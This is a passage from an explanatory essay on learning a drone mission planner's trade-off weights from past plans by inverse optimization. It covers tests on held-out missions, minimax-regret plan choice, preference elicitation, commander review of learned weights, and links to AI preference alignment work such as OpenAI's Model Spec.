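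In Mission 3, if every r between 4/3 and 3 is equally likely, plan V is the better choice on average, but it is the wrong plan whenever r is below 2. Choosing V without asking the planner loses the equivalent of 1.3 flight minutes on average. If the interruption would be a smaller loss than that, the software should ask.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in the building game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The assistant could not see which house the person wanted. It used one neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then used those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and hardly reduced the person's actions.

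Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that when a player corrected one or two misplaced blocks by removing them, the assistant removed the others that were wrong for the same reason.

The players could see a blueprint of the house, so they knew exactly what they wanted, but commanders often don't. The method also needs a model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs from 18 recorded sessions with five people and combined it with planning. An assistant with a poor model of the person would misread corrections, which brings back the problem Skalse and Abate studied.

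### Intent beyond the recorded choices

Other work tries to learn the reasons behind choices. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) separates *correct* actions, which satisfy a request as stated, from the *preferred* one, which also fits what the user left unsaid. Its method, CLIPR, uses conversation to write the user's preferences as a set of rules. Its examples must include cases with several correct actions, because a choice with only one correct option reveals nothing about the user's preferences. A commander could read and dispute such rules, but CLIPR assumes that preferences don't change while the system is in use.

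OpenAI has also made intent more prominent in describing its aims. On October 29, 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions run out. The revision has five values, and OpenAI said that "faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of this approach".

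This is close to the military idea of intent, including the levels of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people want.

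A description of good behaviour doesn't show that models behave that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also criticises many of the new examples for giving little guidance on hard cases, because several considerations already point to the same answer. Similarly, two choices that every plausible r explains are weak evidence about r.

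### Where the comparison fails

Planning software has some advantages. A commander can inspect its few named weights, whereas a reward model's scores depend on millions or billions of parameters, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had to run an experiment to find out that jargon raised the score. Planning software also searches only among plans that meet known constraints, but a language model under training can produce almost any text, including kinds of answers that no annotator compared.

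The list of features also rules out some of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues found. If the cost depends only on flight minutes and exposure minutes, no choice of weights can make detection good in one valley and bad in another. How much this helps depends on how well the list captures what the planner cared about.

Data on a planner's choices are much scarcer than the preference data used to train AI. Dow's planners left 70 plans, whereas the 2,500 comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined were only a sample of one training set. AI developers can also pay people for more comparisons or write pairs that isolate one feature. A staff can ask a planner about invented missions, but it can't arrange real ones with convenient trade-offs.

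A single plan can also matter more than a single answer from a language model, because nobody can undo a flight into an air-defence battery, while a user can ignore a long-winded reply. The difference is smaller when the model acts as an agent and can do things that are hard to reverse.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers reject the aim of aligning AI with people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences are a poor substitute for these. They also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale, so a person who can't rank two options isn't necessarily confused or careless. Preferences change over time, and some are unacceptable. The researchers propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to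 its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also argues that people's preferences form partly through interaction with a system. Measuring only whether preferences are satisfied therefore can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has changed what they want. Similarly, planners who see only cautious proposals may come to regard caution as normal. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often harm society, and calls for a minimum set of properties that no system may violate, whatever people prefer.

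The best reply comes partly from the critics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can be appropriate for a bounded system in a narrow setting, such as travel planning, where people are willing to trade their values against one another. Trading a drone's flight time against its exposure is fairly similar, and a planner who refused to make that trade couldn't assign the drones at all.

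The reply doesn't cover the whole objective. Flying over a village endangers people who have no say in the plan, and 6 minutes of it isn't acceptable just because past planners accepted that much. A commander can limit this time with a constraint, like the floor in *Position*, and use inverse optimization to estimate the weights on flight time and exposure. Past choices are still useful evidence about those weights, even for someone who thinks plans should serve the commander's purpose and not the planner's preferences.

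## How to test learned weights before relying on them

Before software plans real missions with a learned exchange rate, the staff should check whether the rate works for other planners and conditions, how much the remaining uncertainty matters, and whether the commander agrees with the rate. No single test covers all three. The first tests below need only the archive and computing time, while the later ones need the planner's and the commander's time.

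### Predicting held-out plans

The usual test is to fit the weights to some of the old missions and predict the planner's choices in the rest. Researchers often pick the held-out missions at random, as Dixit and colleagues did at Dow, but a random split can hide serious failures. For example, the planner sent ten missions north while the southern corridor was closed. A random split puts some of them in each part, so a learned penalty of 16 minutes on southern routes predicts the held-out northern routes perfectly. If the staff instead fit the weights to missions from before the corridor reopened and test them on later ones, the penalty soon produces wrong predictions.

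The staff can also hold out one planner's missions at a time to see whether the weights describe the whole staff or mainly the person who planned the most missions. Holding out a mission type, such as escort flights, shows whether a rate learned on patrols carries over to that type. Missions from the same morning with the same threat picture should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test partly checks the weights against near-copies of the training data. These splits can leave very few missions to test on. Even if the software correctly predicts all ten of ten held-out missions, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

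In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) studied which scores on one task predict performance on others. They gave a simulated car 200 estimates of each of 40 random sets of user weights and measured how much worse its path was than the best path, judged by the true weights. This score in one traffic situation predicted the same score in five others well (a correlation of 0.92), while the distance between the estimated and true weights predicted it poorly (0.28). So it makes sense to score plans rather than weights. The staff can't compute the same score because they don't know the planner's true weights, but the suboptimality loss of the held-out plans is a rough substitute.

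Neither score predicted anything in another of their simulations, where the features measured how far a robot travelled through particular areas. A penalty on the southern corridor is also tied to a particular area, whereas a minute of flight means the same thing everywhere. Good results in one area are therefore weak evidence for weights on particular places.

A habit that all the planners share, in every period and type of mission, will pass all of these splits.

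### Finding missions where the weights disagree

The next test is to solve each new mission under several sets of weights that fit the archive, and flag the mission if the plans differ. With two features, testing the two ends of the range is enough. In Mission 3, the software returns U at r = 4/3 and V at r = 3, so a person should review the mission before the software picks a plan.

With more features, there are too many combinations of weights to try them all. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment*, point out that evenly spaced weights can give several near-identical plans for a robot fleet and miss other possible behaviours. Their method finds neighbouring weights whose plans differ most and tries the weights halfway between them. It also avoids adding plans that differ by less than the random variation in the fleet's workload.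 Any sample of weights can still miss a small region that gives an unusual plan.

If the planner was inconsistent, no weights fit every choice, and the staff have to decide how much error to allow. If they allow a total loss of up to 5 flight minutes over Missions 1, 2 and 4, r can be between 1 and about 1.42. Plan U is the best choice for Mission 3 throughout that range, so the test no longer flags it. But if the planner knew that the air-defence site in Mission 4 was out of action, the range is again 4/3 to 3 and the test flags it again.

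Zheng and colleagues proposed a related measure in August 2026 as part of their test for outdated plans. They call it *target-domain inverse sensitivity*, and it takes three steps:

1. Find all the weights under which the old plan was optimal in the old conditions.
2. For each of them, compute how much worse the old plan scores than the best plan in the new conditions.
3. Subtract the smallest of these gaps from the largest.

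The result shows how much the ambiguity in the weights can change the assessment of the old plan. The plan is adequate if even the largest gap is within a chosen tolerance, and the organisation should make a new plan if even the smallest gap exceeds it. Otherwise the answer is indeterminate.

The same calculation works for Mission 3 with the range from 4/3 to 3. Suppose the unit already flies V and tolerates a loss of 8 flight minutes. V's gap runs from 0 to 6.7 minutes, so V is adequate whatever the true rate is. If the unit flew U instead, the gap would run from 0 to 10 minutes, and U's adequacy would be indeterminate. That ambiguity comes from the weights, so only more evidence about the planner's preferences could resolve it, not better data on the new threats.

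A plan isn't necessarily right just because all the weights that fit the past choices lead to it. After the ten northern missions, every penalty above 8 minutes fits the archive, and the planner would send the next drone north with any of them, so the test flags nothing.

### Choosing a plan that is safe across the range

Sometimes the software has to choose before anyone can resolve the ambiguity. One approach is to pick the plan that can go least badly wrong. *RIGA* (2023), an algorithm that asks people about their preferences while it searches for solutions, uses the standard definition. The *maximum regret* of a plan x is the most it could lose to any alternative under any weights that are still possible:

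MR(x) = max [w·f(x) − w·f(x′)], over all consistent weights w and feasible plans x′.

The *minimax regret* plan is the one with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is zero, the plan is optimal for the planner even though the weights remain unknown.

In Mission 3, U does worst at r = 3, where it costs 105 and V costs 95. V does worst at r = 4/3, where it costs 70 and U costs 63.3. Choosing U therefore risks 10 flight-minute equivalents and choosing V risks 6.7, so V is the safer choice. Now suppose there is a third plan, Y, with 41 minutes of flight and 20 of exposure:

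| | Maximum regret in flight minutes | Maximum regret in exposure minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan U | 10 | 3.33 |
| Plan V | 6.7 | 5 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 3.25 |

No exchange rate gives Y the lowest weighted sum, yet Y has the lowest maximum regret. Hedging by minimizing maximum regret can therefore favour a compromise that no single set of weights would select.

The last column shows a weakness of the method, which is that its answer can depend on the unit of regret. Without Y, V is safer if the staff count regret in flight minutes, but U is safer if they count it in exposure minutes. Flight minutes are the better unit if the staff know what a flight minute is worth and are unsure about exposure. As a percentage of the best plan's cost, U and V risk exactly the same loss, 10.5%.

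Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, don't require one set of weights to explain every choice. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit weights to one part of the archive.
2. For each mission in the other part, find the smallest angle by which those weights would have to turn to make the planner's choice optimal.
3. Choose an angle that is large enough for a set share of these missions. For 90% coverage with 20 missions, it must be large enough for 19.
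4. In each new mission, pick the plan whose highest cost under any weights within that angle is lowest.

If new missions come from the same distribution as the old ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the set contains weights that explain the planner's next choice. The method doesn't require planners to be consistent, since each choice may come from slightly different weights. But for each choice there must be some weights that explain it, so a choice like plan T would need special treatment.

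Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated people who each had a distorted view of the true costs. Compared with using a single estimate, it reduced the average loss under the true costs by 20–30% in a route-finding problem and 40–57% in a packing problem. It also reduced the loss as the simulated people perceived it by 13.5–23%, which might make people more willing to accept the software's plans. Planning took about half a second per decision instead of a hundredth of a second. However, the method had no benefit when it had only 160 decisions to learn from, and Dow's planners left just 70 plans. The guarantee also stops holding with a new commander or type of mission, because the new choices come from a different distribution.

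Step 4 minimises the highest cost, which can conflict with minimising the highest regret. Lin and colleagues scale all weights to length 1. On that scale, over the range from 4/3 to 3, U costs at most 38 and V at most 42, so their rule would choose U. In the experiments on synthetic data in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), each approach did better on its own criterion. Regret seems more suitable for missions, because a high cost shared by every available plan is no reason to prefer one of them.

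### Asking the planner to choose between two plans

A planner with a minute to spare can settle Mission 3 by choosing between U and V. If the planner chooses V, r lies between 2 and 3, and V is the better plan at every rate in that range. One of these plans is the safest, and the other is the rival that causes its maximum regret. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) forms its questions from the same kind of pair and continues until the remaining regret is acceptable.

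If the aim is to learn r for many future missions, invented pairs are more efficient. A detour that adds 21.7 minutes of flight to avoid 10 minutes of exposure would split the current range in half. An enemy could learn r the same way by moving its batteries. Choosing a pair is harder with more features. Wilde and colleagues consider only plans that are optimal under weights that still seem likely, and pick the two that would each look worst if the other were the right answer. Such plans differ a lot in cost, which should make the question easier. In the car simulation, the simulated users answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% when questions were chosen to reveal as much as possible about the weights.

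That approach found the best path in nearly all trials with the mobile robot after only five questions, even though the robot had 19 weights and the estimated weights were still poor. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) similarly reports finding a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown parameter, but proving that the policy was near-optimal took more questions.

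Finding good pairs of plans to compare can take a long time when generating each plan requires solving a routing problem. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, avoid this delay by generating 10,000 rough plans in advance and grouping those with similar features. They keep 25 estimates of the weights. For each question, they pick two groups at random and take from each the plan that scores best on a mix of average quality and disagreement among the estimates. On routes with ten stops, simulated users needed about 20 questions to bring the average regret below 10%, compared with 66 for an earlier method. Without the grouping, almost every question compared two similar plans and the results were much worse.

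Questioning real people takes more patience than these figures suggest. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), 26 people from academic communities compared outcomes of a transplant system on six features. The algorithm needed 39.8 questions per person on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The learned weights then matched 75.8% of people's answers to ten further random questions. Many of the mismatches were close calls, since agreement rose to 91.2% when the researchers allowed a small margin of error. The study excluded people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions on average. A busy planner may well give up too, so the first few questions should concern trade-offs in upcoming missions.

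Staff can also use questions to find errors that past choices don't reveal. For example, the planner with the exaggerated threat map seemed to have r = 3 but wanted to trade at 2. If a question lists accurate exposure minutes, the answer doesn't depend on the map, so the planner's answers should imply r = 2. The difference between the two values gives the staff a reason to check the map.

Old plans can suggest which feature to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. Wide variation may mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, or that they weren't paying attention to it. The robot says which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's objectives better than random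 questions did. But people don't necessarily care about a feature that hardly varies. For example, every plan from the old airstrip spent 6 minutes over the village because the planner had no alternative.

### Having the commander check the weights

All the tests so far concern the planner's preferences, but the commander's may differ. A list of weights is hard to judge, so the staff should translate it into trade-offs. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) does this by comparing a robot's plan with alternatives that each improve one objective. For Mission 3 at r = 2.5, this approach would give something like: "Plan U would save 20 minutes of flight but add 10 minutes of exposure. The software rejected it because the time saved is not worth the extra exposure."

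They also advise against reporting sums of made-up scores. People can understand that a robot will be "somewhat intrusive at 2 locations", but a total intrusiveness of 7 means little to them. In their experiment, explanations of this kind made people significantly better at judging whether a robot's plan was the best for their own priorities, and more confident in their judgments.

Some errors in the learned weights are obvious once they are put into words. A commander would probably immediately reject "the software will fly up to 16 extra minutes to avoid the southern corridor." An r of 4 that came from the same closure is harder to catch, because "four minutes of flight for each minute of exposure" sounds like ordinary caution. Commanders may also approve statements without considering them carefully, and the interview at Dow showed how easy it is to agree with a finished list. The staff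 could include a few statements that reverse the learned priorities and see whether the commander objects. This may be the best check available, since *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive way to assess whether people understand a reward function.

It may help to ask the commander about results instead of plans. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare figures for the whole transplant system, such as one-year survival on the waiting list and the average distance a donor heart travels, rather than decide which patient should get a heart. The commander could likewise compare two possible months, one with more hours of coverage and the other with fewer drones lost. These comparisons are closer to the commander's intent, but the staff would need a reliable estimate of how the weights affect those results.

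### Comparing with weights stated in advance

The commander can also write down rough weights before seeing the learned ones, so that the learned weights don't influence them. Chan and colleagues note that inverse optimization often uses such numbers as its prior guess. For a test, however, the staff should report how far apart the stated and learned weights are and not blend them, because blending would hide the disagreement.

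If the commander writes r = 2, the planner's choices in Missions 1 and 2 both fit. If the commander writes r = 1, the choice in Mission 1 was 5 flight minutes worse than the alternative. At r = 5, the choice in Mission 2 was 20 minutes worse. In either case, the commander and the planner can discuss the mission where the gap appears. The calculation alone doesn't show whether the planner was too cautious, the file lacks a constraint, or the commander picked a number without thinking through what it implied.

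If a supplier won't disclose the weights in its software, the staff can test the software's choices instead. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) design a "driver's test" for this purpose in *Value Alignment Verification*. Suppose the commander would add 15 minutes to a flight to avoid 10 minutes of exposure, but not 25. If the software accepts the first detour and declines the second, its r is between 1.5 and 2.5. Brown and colleagues prove that short tests can work if the software reliably optimises a weighted sum of the same features the tester uses. The proof doesn't cover software with a hidden extra feature, such as a penalty on the south.

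Agreement between stated and learned weights is reassuring, but the commander may have trained the planner or picked up the same habits.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Legal limits and rules of engagement should be constraints, outside the learned weights. Dixit and colleagues handled physical limits and established business rules this way and learned only the objective. If a rule is only a weight, however large, the software will break it when the alternative scores worse. For example, if the penalty for entering a protected zone equals 100 flight minutes, the software will enter it when going around adds 101. But constraints may leave no feasible plan, and someone with authority then has to decide what to do under time pressure. Constraints also go out of date, so each needs an owner and a review date, or the software will keep avoiding a corridor that reopened months ago. Some rules,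 such as weighing likely civilian harm against military advantage, need a person's judgment in each case and can't become a simple constraint.

Recording the reason for each edit helps separate preferences from facts. An edit marked "airspace closed" should update the constraints, and one marked "site out of action" should update the threat picture. Only an edit marked as a preference should change the weights. Giving reasons takes time, and a tired planner may click the first option on a menu, so the staff could ask only about edits that would change the weights a lot or that contradict earlier choices.

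Finally, the software should stop using learned weights when the commander or the type of mission changes, even though this discards evidence that may still be good. Until more choices accumulate, it can use weights the new commander has stated, or keep a wide range of possible weights and choose plans by minimax regret.

Conditions can also change gradually, with no obvious date for a review. Zheng and colleagues built a monitor for this and applied it to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. An ordinary test for changes in the data raised an alarm at every check from the start. Their monitor first raised an alarm in June 2016, when it estimated that the zones had become more than 20% worse than the best available plan. The zones that replaced them in 2019 reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%. But in a separate experiment with simulated changes,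 the monitor's underlying test missed about a third of the largest harmful shifts of one kind. The staff should therefore set a review date even if the monitor raises no alarm.
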